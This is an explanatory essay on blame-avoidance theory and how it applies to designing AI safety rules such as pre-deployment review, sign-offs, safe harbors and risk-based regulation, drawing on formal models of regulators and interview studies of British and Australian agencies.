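# Blame Avoidance and the Design of AI Safety Rules

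## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for acting to limit the blame one would bear if something went wrong. Since the 1980s, they have used it to explain why governments set up expert commissions, hand decisions to independent agencies and limit their own discretion with automatic rules. Applied to artificial intelligence, the claim is that officials and companies often choose safety rules that will protect them after an accident, whether or not the rules make an accident less likely. Legislators and regulators are now writing safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

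Suppose an official must decide whether a company may release a new model. Release carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 200 people, so it would cause two deaths on average. Holding the model back for a year would lead to ten deaths, because hospitals would go without a diagnostic tool built on it. After an accident, newspapers could name the victims and print the official's approval letter beside the names. Nobody can tell which patients would have lived with the better tool, so nobody will hold the official to account for their deaths. An official who cares mainly about keeping the job will therefore hold the model back.

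The same official may also be too lenient. If the model would cause small frauds spread over millions of people, and no one could trace them to one release, the official has little to fear from approving it. The official can also avoid blame by having someone else sign. So the theory predicts attention to harm that people can see and trace to a decision, rather than caution in general.

### Where the idea comes from

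In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. A politician who takes a hundred dollars from one voter and gives it to another can therefore expect to lose more goodwill than they gain. Weaver concluded that politicians will sometimes give up discretion even where it would let them claim considerable credit.

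Weaver, in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), later described how this works in practice. One method is to hand an unpopular decision to a commission. Congress did this with military base closings, where a commission's list took effect unless Congress voted to reject it. Another is a trigger that sets off an unpopular change automatically, such as a pension cut when the fund's finances worsen, so that lawmakers get the change with "clean hands". An AI law that halted any model above a set test score would be a trigger of this kind. Triggers do not bind politicians very tightly, though. Swedish and German politicians softened their automatic pension cuts before elections.

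The electoral evidence is more mixed than the psychological evidence. In experiments, people need less negative information than positive information to reach a judgment, and they punish politicians faster than they reward them. But in data on welfare reforms, voters punished governments for cuts about as much as they rewarded them for expansions. This weakens Weaver's account of voters more than his account of politicians, who may fear blame more than the polls justify. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, argue that officeholders respond to the threat they perceive, whatever its actual size. Appointed officials also have some reason to fear blame. Research by Nielsen and Moynihan, reported in The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats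 responsible, but only when the data suggested poor results.

The most widely used sorting of blame-avoidance methods comes from the political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game*. Hood has three:

- Presentational strategies shape what the public thinks happened. A rule that has companies publish a safety statement with each release gives them something to point to later.
- Agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else. A rule that has an outside auditor certify each model moves it from the regulator to the auditor.
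- Policy strategies change what an organization does, or the procedure it follows, so as to leave less to criticize. A rule that tells inspectors to pass any model that clears a fixed list of tests leaves them no judgment to defend, and the completed checklist becomes their defense.

Hinterleitner (2020) argues in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* that agency and policy strategies generally have to be in place before blame arrives, because a minister who reassigns responsibility during a scandal convinces nobody. Once blame has arrived, mostly presentational strategies remain. The design of safety rules therefore belongs almost wholly to the earlier stage, which Hinterleitner and Sager call anticipatory, as opposed to reactive, blame avoidance.

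In Hinterleitner and Sager's two-stage model, an event becomes a public controversy with probability *p*, and the controversy then damages the officeholder with probability *q*. Their model starts from the event. If we also include the probability *a* that a decision leads to harm in the first place, the officeholder's chance of suffering for that decision is *a* × *p* × *q*. If *a* is 2%, *p* is 80% and *q* is 50%, that chance is 0.8%.

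Halving any one of the three numbers lowers the official's risk to 0.4%. A safeguard that works lowers *a*, keeping an incident out of the news lowers *p*, and having an expert panel endorse the decision lowers *q*. Hinterleitner and Sager note, for example, that officials who grant early parole to dangerous offenders often rely on expert commissions to back decisions for which the officials themselves bear political responsibility. All three measures help the official equally, but only the safeguard helps the public, unless the panel also catches dangerous cases and so lowers *a* too.

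### The instruments

In a pre-deployment review, a government or outside body examines a product before release, with or without the power to stop it. In the current American example, an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Approval regulation, the stronger form, requires testing and lets a regulator refuse release, as with new drugs.

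A sign-off is a formal statement by a named person or body that a product or process is acceptable, and it makes someone answerable in advance. British financial regulation relies on a related kind of personal accountability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the conduct rules for senior managers, under which firms must report breaches to the regulator and a breach can bring penalties.

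A safe harbor is a rule that shields a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE bill would give AI developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in return for disclosing how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed a similar exchange for frontier developers. Softer versions exist without a statute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm will owe less after a failure if it followed official guidance.

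All of these can be part of risk-based regulation, which bases rules and inspections on the estimated likelihood and size of harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, obligations become more onerous as the risk rises, according to Chambers' *The EU’s approach to AI liability*.

Each arrangement could protect some people and leave others more exposed.

| Rule | Whom it could protect | Whom it could expose |
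|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment review | The legislator, who can point to the reviewing agency; the company, which can say the government saw the model first | The regulator, above all one that had power to refuse |
| Sign-off | Executives and officials who relied on the signature | The auditor or employee who signed |
| Safe harbor | The company that met the conditions; its auditor, if the shield extends that far | Injured people, who may lose a claim |
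| Risk-based regulation | The regulator, who can say an uninspected product ranked low | Whoever did the ranking |

### Motive and effect

People who call a safety rule "blame avoidance" may mean that its makers wanted protection from blame, or that the rule, once in force, moves blame from one party to another. The second is blame shifting, which can happen even if no one intended it.

A legislator who creates an expert panel only to avoid blame might still get a panel that does its job well. If a legislator creates the same panel because they sincerely want expertise, the public might still blame the experts rather than the legislator after an accident. Attempts to shift blame can also fail. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) points to a growing literature in which delegation to third parties improves a government's chances of escaping blame, but *The Risk Game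 and the Blame Game* (Hood, 2002) lists counterexamples. After England and Wales privatized their water supply in 1989, voters seem to have put at least part of the blame for drinking-water safety on politicians. Something similar happened in the United States after airline deregulation, even though accidents were becoming rarer.

In the same article, Hood remarks that a government that picks advisers from one school of thought is more likely to get a unanimous verdict to shelter behind, but other experts are also more likely to contest that verdict. The politicians then end up sharing the blame they hoped to pass to their advisers.

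Motive is the harder of the two to establish. In a review of *The Blame Game*, Brendan Boerbaitz objected that researchers must either uncover what officials really wanted or guess it from the consequences, and that an official who delegates to get better decisions looks just like one who delegates to avoid blame. Hinterleitner and Sager accept much the same limit and add two reasons for it. Officeholders can use fragmented structures to avoid blame even if nobody built them for that purpose. Also, when the protection works very well, blameworthy events seldom surface, so researchers have little to observe.

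One proposed test is to trace an institution back to the decisions that created it. Another is to compare policy areas where the risk of blame is high with areas where it is low. Officials who delegate a decision give up the credit if it goes well, so if the claim is right, they should delegate mainly where things often go wrong. The comparison is useful, but areas with a high risk of blame also tend to be dangerous and hard to understand, and a government that cared only about safety would want more expert bodies there too.

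Motives other than blame avoidance can produce the same rules, and several often mix within one person. Under industry capture, companies obtain a safe harbor because it saves them money, and legislators' fear of blame plays little part. An agency that wants a reputation for competence may conspicuously block a few products. Real uncertainty can justify delay on its own. Governments also need information. A voluntary review with no power to block models is sensible if its purpose is to let security agencies learn early what a model can do to computer networks, though it looks like a token gesture to anyone who expects it to stop dangerous models.

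Fear of blame can also make people safer. Hood argues that blaming helps to establish who is responsible, and people who know they will be held responsible for an accident have a reason to prevent it. Boerbaitz reports Hood's further argument that an agency head who responds to a failure by giving powers to an advisory board may both deflect future blame and improve the agency's work. Fear of blame works in the public's favor when preventing the harm is the easiest way to escape blame, but people will tend to produce a signed form instead if it protects them just as well and is easier.

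### Four tests

Researchers can study a rule's effects even when they can't study the motives behind it. Four questions cover most of what they would want to know.

**Does protection depend on documents or on verified precautions?** Some safe harbors protect a company if it produces documents, whatever they show about safety (a paper condition). Others protect it only if someone independent confirms that a precaution works or that the company took it (a verified condition). The RISE bill's disclosure duties are a paper condition. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that under risk-based AI rules, audits and certificates multiply until "Control is inferred from process rather than demonstrated through effect." The warning is plausible, but documents can still be useful. Investigators can read them after an accident, and a company that has to write down its test plan sometimes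 finds that it doesn't have one.

**Who bears the loss after an accident, with and without the rule?** The comparison is needed because a rule that shields developers from lawsuits takes nothing from people who could not have won one anyway. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) is the opposite of a safe harbor. It would make a frontier developer pay for all catastrophic harm its model caused, and victims would not have to prove a defect. Blame and financial liability can also fall on different parties. In the Uber crash that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) discusses, prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim.

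*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) offers a way to measure such movement. Mock jurors first divide the fault for an accident among a list of candidates that includes the AI system, then divide it again with the system removed from the list. If a juror had assigned 15% to the AI system, that 15% must be reassigned to the remaining candidates. The study's benchmark is that the company that deployed the system takes on all of it, and departures from that benchmark are generally treated as "blame leakage".

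One test is whether the review ever changes a decision, measured by counting refusals, delays and changes to the product. A count of zero refusals proves little, since companies may fix or withdraw weak products before submitting them, so the record of changes matters more. Outsiders need access to that record, or at least to the procedure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

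Whether a rule reduces harm is the most important question and the hardest to answer. If a serious accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and a rule halves that chance, decades of records may show no difference. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes risk migrating from regulated to unregulated fields and from visible to opaque actors, so that figures for the regulated field improve while the total does not. A full count also has to include the harm caused by delay, such as the harm to the ten patients in the invented case, who would not appear in any accident report.

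A rule can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, an independent check may show that a safeguard works while users switch to a product without one. Few researchers have applied any of these tests directly to AI rules, because most of the rules are new and serious accidents are still rare. Most of the evidence comes from older fields such as medicines, aviation and finance, where regulators have kept records for decades, and from models and experiments that isolate one part of the problem.

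## Formal models of approval and immunity

A reviewer can err by releasing a bad product or by refusing a good one. A formal model assigns a loss to each error and gives the conditions under which release has the lower expected loss, first for the public and then for a reviewer who fears blame.

### The reviewer's threshold

Suppose a product is bad with probability *p*. If the reviewer releases a bad product, it does harm *H*. If the reviewer refuses a good one, the public loses a benefit *B*. On average, then, release costs the public *pH* and refusal costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is better for society when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

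*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

With *H* = 100 and *B* = 25, the threshold is 25/125, or 0.20, so the public should accept up to a 20% chance that the product is bad.

Now suppose people blame the reviewer for a share *a* of the visible harm and a share *b* of the unseen loss. (This *a* and *p* are unrelated to the letters in the two-stage model of controversies.) Release now costs the reviewer *apH* and refusal costs *b*(1 − *p*)*B*, so the reviewer releases only when:

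*p* < *bB* / (*bB* + *aH*)

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, this comes to 2.5/92.5, or about 0.027, so the reviewer refuses every product with more than a 2.7% chance of being bad. For a product with a 10% chance, the public's expected loss is 10 if the reviewer releases it and 22.5 if the reviewer refuses it, so refusal leaves the public worse off by 12.5 on average. The reviewer still refuses it, because the reviewer's own expected loss is 9 for releasing it and only 2.25 for refusing it.

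This reviewer's threshold depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Halving both leaves it at 2.7%, so protecting reviewers from criticism in general would not make this one any bolder. It would make a difference to a reviewer who counts the public's losses in full as well as the blame. Halving the blame raises that reviewer's threshold from 12.6% to 15.3%.

The 0.9 and 0.1 are invented, and the real values can't be derived algebraically. There is some reason to think *b* is small for medicines, because even specialists have trouble detecting wrong refusals. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, the political scientists Carpenter and Ting (2007) had records on 32,216 compounds at various stages of development, but they limited their statistics to bad drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Most drugs on sale abroad eventually win American approval, and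 if every country refused a good drug, nobody would have the evidence to show that it was good. Critics of the FDA often cite an estimate that the late arrival of one heart drug caused over 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting found no rigorous method behind it and no attempt to replicate it.

Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, has said that officials there made decisions defensively to avoid visible errors. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, which quotes Miller, adds that wrong refusals tend not to correct themselves. Miller is a prominent critic of the agency, and we can't determine the size of the bias from one insider's account.

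### What makes a reviewer lenient

The bias reverses when the people harmed by delay know who they are. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator under pressure from drug companies and organized patients, such as people with AIDS, who can make delay politically damaging. In a separate analysis of FDA review times, Carpenter found that reviews were shorter for diseases with more media coverage and for those whose richest advocacy group had more money. The party in control of Congress or the White House made no visible difference.

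In the threshold formula, such pressure raises *b*. If *b* is 0.6 and the harm from a bad product is so scattered that *a* is only 0.1, the reviewer's threshold rises to 60%. The reviewer would then release a product that is more likely bad than good, even though the public would want it stopped once the probability that it is bad reached 20%.

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, the economist Clare Leaver (2009) studies how such pressure affects a regulator who wants to do a good job but also wants to look competent to future employers and fellow professionals. The regulator must choose whether to be tough or generous with an electricity company. Being tough, for example by opening a review that could lower the company's prices, is right if the company's costs have fallen and wrong if they have risen. Only the company knows its costs for certain. The regulator has an estimate, which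 is more reliable for able regulators than for weak ones, but outsiders can't tell the two kinds apart.

The company announces that it will complain in public if the regulator is tough by mistake, and it keeps quiet about mistaken generosity. Suppose half of all regulators are able and judge costs correctly 90% of the time, the other half do so 60% of the time, and each regulator acts on its estimate. Outsiders who see a generous decision learn nothing about the regulator's ability, so they still put the chance that the regulator is able at 50%. They put it at 60% after a tough decision that proves right and at 20% after one that proves wrong.

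An able regulator whose estimate shows falling costs can therefore expect a standing of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%, from being tough, compared with 50% from leaving the company alone. A weak regulator with the same estimate can expect only 44% from being tough, so it looks better if it leaves the company alone.

Weak regulators can't all be generous all the time, regardless of their estimates. If they were, toughness would become proof of ability, and they would start to imitate it. Leaver shows that when reputation matters enough to them, they sometimes follow their estimate and sometimes are generous regardless of it. The company therefore gets too many generous decisions without bribing anyone.

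The direction of the bias depends on who complains. If the company publicized only decisions that were mistakenly generous to it, weak regulators would be too tough. If outsiders learned about every mistake, or about none, the bias would disappear. If a reviewer delayed an AI developer's release, the developer would know exactly what the delay cost and could say so in public, while the victims of small, untraceable frauds would stay quiet. Leaver's remedies include independent audits that publicize good decisions as well as bad ones, and support for groups that would complain when regulators are too generous.

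In an earlier version of the paper, Leaver (2007) tested the model on American state utility commissions. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and Leaver reasoned that those on short terms think more about their next job and so have more to fear from criticism. The theory of regulatory capture, in which companies buy favorable decisions, implies instead that commissioners on long terms should be more lenient toward companies, because long terms give both sides time to build the trust that a corrupt bargain needs.

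The data covered 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in the chance that a utility faced a price review in a given year. The increase was about 12 points for utilities whose costs had fallen most, and there was none for those whose costs had risen most. Household electricity bills were about $20 a year lower for each extra year of term.

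The test has two weak points. State records did not always show whether the commission or the company had asked for a review, and companies ask for reviews when they want to charge more. But if company requests explained the result, prices should have been higher under long terms, and they were lower. Commissioners may also get better at the job with experience. Leaver replies that reviews dropped at once in states that shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost experience. That is suggestive, but Leaver did not follow individual commissioners, and accepts that some may have been open to both bribes and flattery. The evidence against plain capture is stronger than the evidence that fear of criticism explains the result.

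### Waiting and choosing what to submit

Real reviewers can also wait, and waiting is sometimes right for reasons unrelated to blame. Releasing the earlier product, which has a 10% chance of being bad, brings the public a net 12.5 on average (22.5 in benefit less 10 in harm). Suppose a further test would show for certain whether the product is bad, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a good product by a fifth, from 25 to 20. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 20, or 18, so a reviewer who cared only about the public would wait.

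In Carpenter's 2004 model, a regulator watches noisy evidence of harm accumulate and assumes that reversing an approval would damage its reputation. It approves a drug only when the payoff from approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more. It may therefore delay a drug whose benefits already outweigh its dangers.

In the model, companies with many earlier applications get quicker decisions because the regulator knows them better and has less left to learn. This holds even for companies with a worse than average safety reputation. Carpenter argues that even a neutral regulator would approve big companies' applications faster, although an outsider who saw this pattern would suspect favoritism.

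In Carpenter and Ting's model, companies also choose what to submit. A company knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can run up to two trials, whose results everyone sees, and after each it can apply, test again or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the company, so it would rather stop some products that the company would like to sell.

Companies with the worst products give up before applying, so no count of refusals includes them. Among those that do apply, the regulator can't separate products just below its standard from those just above it, so it wrongly approves some and wrongly refuses others. Raising the standard reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. A regulator that starts out pessimistic also causes a less visible loss, because companies with good products keep testing when they could have applied.

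More surprisingly, the regulator approves more bad products when applying is expensive. It assumes that only a confident company would bother, and so approves more readily. A long and costly filing can thus make a reviewer less cautious without containing any better evidence of safety, at least in a model where the regulator takes the expense as a signal.

The model does not specify why the regulator's standard is higher. Carpenter and Ting say it may reflect the caution of citizens or legislators who fear a safety disaster. It could equally reflect the official's own fear of scandal, and the regulator would make the same decisions either way.

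The simple threshold also leaves out a benefit of the higher standard. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that companies facing such a regulator test more than they would for their own purposes. The test results can be useful to others even when the regulator is too cautious. Companies would have less reason to produce these results under a review without a veto.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would transfer easily to frontier AI. Drug regulators usually know what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and have standard statistical methods for estimating how often it will. Frontier AI may cause harms that nobody has listed. A reviewer then has no reliable *p* to compare with a threshold, and two honest reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

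This uncertainty leaves more room for defensive decisions, which officials make because they are easier to justify afterward. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator who faces a poorly understood innovation and whom outsiders will judge once they know how it turned out. The regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. With the earlier numbers, delaying release for a while without learning anything would cut the public's expected gain from 12.5 to 8. A long delay is therefore better evidence of blame avoidance when the reviewer can't name anything it hopes to learn by waiting.

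### Reputation

Carpenter explains regulators' behavior by reputation, a broader concept than blame. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, describes an FDA that the public sees as a protector of patients and a careful judge of science, and that drug companies see as something closer to a police force. These images give the agency much of its power. In the 2004 article, Carpenter writes that a good reputation can win an agency public support, get it more authority and discretion from politicians, ward off political attacks, and help it recruit and keep good staff. Of these benefits, only warding off attacks is blame avoidance in the usual sense.

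The threshold model has no term for the credit an agency can earn by refusing approval. The FDA, for example, did not approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries, and observers say that decision helped the agency gain wider powers in 1962.

The two theories make different predictions about delegation. An official who wanted only to avoid blame would gladly let someone else hold the veto, while an agency that wanted to build a reputation would keep it, because people can admire the agency only for decisions they know it made. The FDA has built much of its influence on its veto, which fits the reputation theory better, although Congress decides who holds the veto, so the agency could not simply give it away.

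Both theories imply that an agency will be reluctant to withdraw a product it has approved. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, noted that the FDA office that approved new drugs also held the legal authority over them once they were on sale, while the agency's safety specialists could only advise. To withdraw a drug, the approving office would have had to admit its own mistake, and critics inside the agency had complained since the 1960s that colleagues resisted reopening old decisions. Carpenter finds this explanation plausible but says it is "certainly difficult to prove". If it is right, fear of blame can make an office strict before release and slow to act afterward, so a bad product does more harm before it is removed.

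In "Drug Kingpin", a review of Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Miller was not persuaded that reputation explains much about what moves regulators. Miller put more weight on the public seeing wrongful approvals far more readily than wrongful delays. The two views overlap a good deal, since visible disasters also hurt a reputation most. In a footnote to *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preliminary draft, Carpenter writes that mathematical models of this kind do not get most things right ("my own models most certainly do not"), but values them for identifying the incentives that matter.

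### Liability, poor firms and safe harbors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared approval rules, which apply before anyone gets hurt, with liability lawsuits, which come afterward. Liability works well when the company knows more about its risks than a regulator does, because the prospect of paying for harm gives it a reason to use what it knows. It also costs little to run, since courts get involved only after an accident. Rules set in advance work better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is scattered, slow to appear or hard to trace. Many dangerous activities have features that favor each approach, and Shavell concluded that society should often use both.

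Suppose a precaution costs a company 4 and cuts the risk of an accident from 2% to 1%, and that an accident does harm of 1,000. The precaution lowers expected harm from 20 to 10, so the total expected cost, including the precaution, falls from 20 to 14. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will therefore take the precaution, which is also best for society.

Now suppose the company has only 300. After an accident it pays all 300, and the victims are not compensated for the rest of their losses. Skipping the precaution costs the company 2% of 300, or 6. Taking it costs 4 plus 1% of 300, or 7. The company skips the precaution, even though taking it would save society 6.

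Legal scholars call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers whether frontier AI developers could be judgment-proof, and also lists the hope of a government bailout and founders' overconfidence among the factors that can weaken the threat of a lawsuit. Making a developer liable for all catastrophic harm, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would, does not by itself solve the problem if the harm exceeds the developer's assets.

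A safe harbor also changes the payoffs, and its effect depends on the condition attached. Suppose the documents for a paper condition cost 1 and the independent check for a verified condition also costs 1.

| Rule | Company's assets | Cost to company without precaution | Cost to company with precaution | Precaution taken? | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 1,000 | 20 | 14 | Yes | 0 |
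| Shield, paper condition | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | No | 20 |
| Shield, verified condition | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | Yes | 10 |
| Full liability | 300 | 6 | 7 | No | 14 |
| Shield, paper condition | 300 | 1 | 5 | No | 20 |
| Shield, verified condition | 300 | 6 | 5 | Yes | 10 |

The paper condition fails for both companies. Each spends 1 on filing its documents, skips the precaution and leaves the victims to bear all of the harm.

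The verified condition improves safety only with the poorer company. The richer one would have taken the precaution anyway, so the shield just moves an expected loss of 10 from the company to the people it injures. With the poorer company, the victims' expected loss falls from 14 to 10, so they gain on average even though they lose the right to sue. Fewer people get hurt, but those who do receive nothing, where they would otherwise have shared 300.

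With these numbers, the shield's verified condition changes what a company does only if the company owns between 250 and 400, which is quite a narrow range. A company that owns more takes the precaution under ordinary liability. A company that owns less does not take it even for the shield, because losing everything 2% of the time costs it less than 5. To judge whether a safe harbor would improve safety, a legislator would therefore need to know how much the companies own compared with the harm they could do. Studies of existing liability shields can measure the effects, but those shields cover other industries.

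For the poorest companies, a direct rule or compulsory insurance would do better. Suppose the law requires cover for the full 1,000, and the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution. A fair premium is then about 10 with the precaution and 20 without it. The company faces the same choice as a rich one, a total of 14 with the precaution or 20 without it, and victims get paid. Trout, who works at a company that insures AI risks, favors compulsory cover for catastrophic harm from frontier AI, ideally from a specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. Trout also reports the objections that insurance weakens a company's own reason to be careful, and that some insurers have cut prices to win customers or encouraged box-ticking that helps a client avoid liability.

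Both the insurer and the verified condition depend on someone who can tell a real precaution from a pretended one. Suppose the company with 300 only pretends, and the checker misses the pretense half the time. The company pays 1 for the check and faces its usual expected loss of 6 half the time, for a total of 4, which is less than the 5 it would pay to be honest. With these numbers, the verified condition stops working once the checker misses more than a third of pretenses.

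The checker is also a reviewer, with their own *a* and *b*. If the company picks and pays the checker, the checker may lose a client immediately by refusing a certificate, while a wrongly granted certificate is discovered only if there is an accident, which happens 2% of the time.

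## Interviews and surveys inside regulators

The formal models show what follows if reviewers fear blame. Researchers who interview officials can find out whether they do fear it and how they respond. Most of this research was done in British, Australian and German public bodies, and none of it inside an AI regulator.

### Six British risks

An agency that publishes more about its work gives its critics more to find, so demands for openness are a good opportunity to study officials under threat of blame. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) did this by comparing six areas of British regulation: radon gas in homes, dangerous dogs, road accidents, benzene from car exhausts, pesticide residues in food and water, and the release of convicted child sex offenders. Only the last three had faced growing pressure for openness over the previous two decades.

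Hood and Rothstein started with three hypotheses. Agencies might comply with demands. They might use every demand for their own purposes, especially avoiding blame, and change as little as possible. Or they might give way in stages, first resisting, then reorganizing, and changing their values only if the pressure continued.

There was some evidence for each hypothesis in all three areas, but only drinking water clearly went through the stages. In 1980 a European directive limited pesticides in water to 0.1 parts per billion, which in practice meant almost none. British officials assumed that the water met the limit and saw little need to monitor it. When research revealed many breaches, ministers said most were harmless and told suppliers they could ignore the limit if they met health-based limits, which were generally looser. The rules that came with privatization in 1989 required companies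 to monitor residues and disclose the results. The companies spent about £2 billion on compliance and charged it to their customers. Hood and Rothstein attribute the change to the government losing its interest in secrecy once it no longer owned the suppliers. If ministers were right that most breaches were harmless, much of the spending did very little to improve safety.

The case of released sex offenders is more informative about paperwork. Until the 1990s the state had no duty to track where they lived, and police, probation officers and social services rarely shared what they knew. A 1997 law made the police keep a register of names and addresses. If someone on the register offended again, people could now blame the agencies that had known about them.

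The agencies responded by managing offenders jointly, which meant that no single agency would bear all the blame for a tragedy. They also adopted written checklists for assessing risk, officially to improve decisions and direct scarce staff to the right cases. Many interviewees said the checklists also gave officials a procedural defense if an offender committed another crime.

The same steps led police, probation officers and trusted voluntary groups to exchange information they had previously kept to themselves. Hood and Rothstein concluded that this improved knowledge across the whole system, even if the police had mainly wanted to share the blame.

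The procedures also led police and probation officers to protect themselves by rating many offenders as high risk, which put a heavier burden on the bodies that had to house them. A few local councils refused to house them, and the central government had to create secure accommodation in a prison for the hardest cases.

For benzene, the government set a target for 2004, by which time officials expected cleaner engines and fuels to have achieved most of the necessary reduction. It made local councils responsible for assessing the air, although central and local government shared responsibility for the roads. A council that missed the target could defend itself by having prepared an action plan, a condition it could meet with paperwork.

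None of the three hypotheses fit well alone, so Hood and Rothstein combined the second and third. They proposed that agencies that expect more blame try one response after another until the pressure eases. Agencies may delay, deny the problem, reorganize, drop a service, write procedures or prepare their excuses in advance, in any order. This model describes the cases well, but they derived it from those same cases, and a model that allows any order is hard to refute. They also traced responses only in the three areas under pressure. In their summary of road safety, where pressure had hardly grown, they describe traffic engineering as "protocolized" too, so fear of exposure can't be the only reason officials write procedures.

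### Choosing which failures to accept

Risk-based regulation gives an agency a different kind of protection. The legal scholar Black interviewed senior regulators in Canada, Britain and Australia for *The Development of Risk Based Regulation in Financial Services* (2004). Of the regulators studied, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, had the worst failure on its record. The insurer HIH collapsed in March 2001 with an estimated shortfall of A$5.5 billion, and a royal commission found that APRA had "missed every opportunity" to act on the warning signs.

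Under the system APRA then built, supervisors score a firm from 0 to 4 on its business risks, its management and its capital. The system raises each score to the fourth power, so a 2 counts 16 times as much as a 1, and a 4 counts 256 times as much. Suppose a firm scores 1 on nine equally weighted items and 4 on the tenth. Its ordinary average is 1.3, which looks safe, but averaging the fourth powers and taking the fourth root gives about 2.3. APRA wanted this effect because supervisors who saw mostly low scores tended to conclude that all was well.

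APRA also rates the damage a failure would do, mainly by the size of the firm's Australian assets. The two ratings together determine how supervisors must treat the firm:

| Damage if the firm fails | Low chance of failure | Low-medium | High-medium | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Normal | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure | Restructure |
| High | Normal | Oversight | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure |
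| Medium | Normal | Normal | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure |
| Low | Normal | Normal | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure |

Black reads the grid as APRA's answer to "what failures can we risk?" An insurer with a low-medium chance of failing gets only routine attention if it is small, but closer supervision if it is large. If the small insurer fails, APRA can reply that it had decided beforehand where to focus its effort. In a later article, *Managing regulatory risks and defining the parameters of blame* (2006), Black argues that a regulator with such a framework is trying to define which failures are acceptable, and so what people may blame it for. An AI regulator that ranked models by likelihood and size of harm would make the same kind of choice.

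According to Bright Law's *APRA responds to Government's Statement of Expectations*, the Australian government confirmed that regulation "cannot and should not seek to guarantee a zero failure rate". When a parliamentary committee criticized APRA's response to rogue traders' loss of A$360 million at National Australia Bank, APRA's chairman cited the new framework as proof that the agency chose its priorities methodically. Black concluded that such frameworks gave regulators "a shield to wave at attackers", although in practice they could not deflect blame so easily.

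Blame was only one reason for the system, however. APRA had taken over the work of eleven agencies with different habits, and it had less money than they did. It began developing risk-based methods in 1999, two years before HIH collapsed. The collapse sped up the work and made the result stricter.

The stricter system, which APRA built as a defense against blame, also changed what supervisors did, and they started intervening earlier. They could no longer choose a gentler response than the grid required, and one official told Black that this ended the "easy life" of avoiding confrontation. APRA's direct contact with firms rose by more than 20%, and its enforcement actions almost doubled between 2001 and 2003. Some of that increase may reflect the mood after HIH's collapse.

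A supervisor who disliked the required response could adjust the scores to get a different one. APRA's managers knew this and set up panels to review the ratings of the largest firms. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) itself chose a score to fit a decision. It had already decided to spend money on credit unions, so it gave them a higher impact rating than they merited to justify the spending.

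### Where the protection fails

The FSA promoted its framework to staff by telling them that nobody would criticize them if they followed it. Black and Baldwin (2010) explain in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* that if following the framework is an official's safest course, the official has little reason to raise a risk that it leaves out. Before the financial crisis, for example, risk was becoming concentrated and the banks' connections made them all vulnerable together, but regulators assumed that banks spread risk safely when they packaged loans and sold them on.

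A British government review had recommended a small number of random inspections to catch risks that a scoring system misses. Black found that the FSA did no random inspections of the firms it rated low impact, which were more than 80% of those it regulated. For a while the FSA also practically stopped taking enforcement action against these firms, until it realized that they would come to see themselves as unregulated.

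Staff do not always trust the promise of protection either. Black and Baldwin write that when senior managers do not make clear that they will accept mistakes and gaps, officials go back to protecting themselves. They may then act on their own political risk instead of the risk scores.

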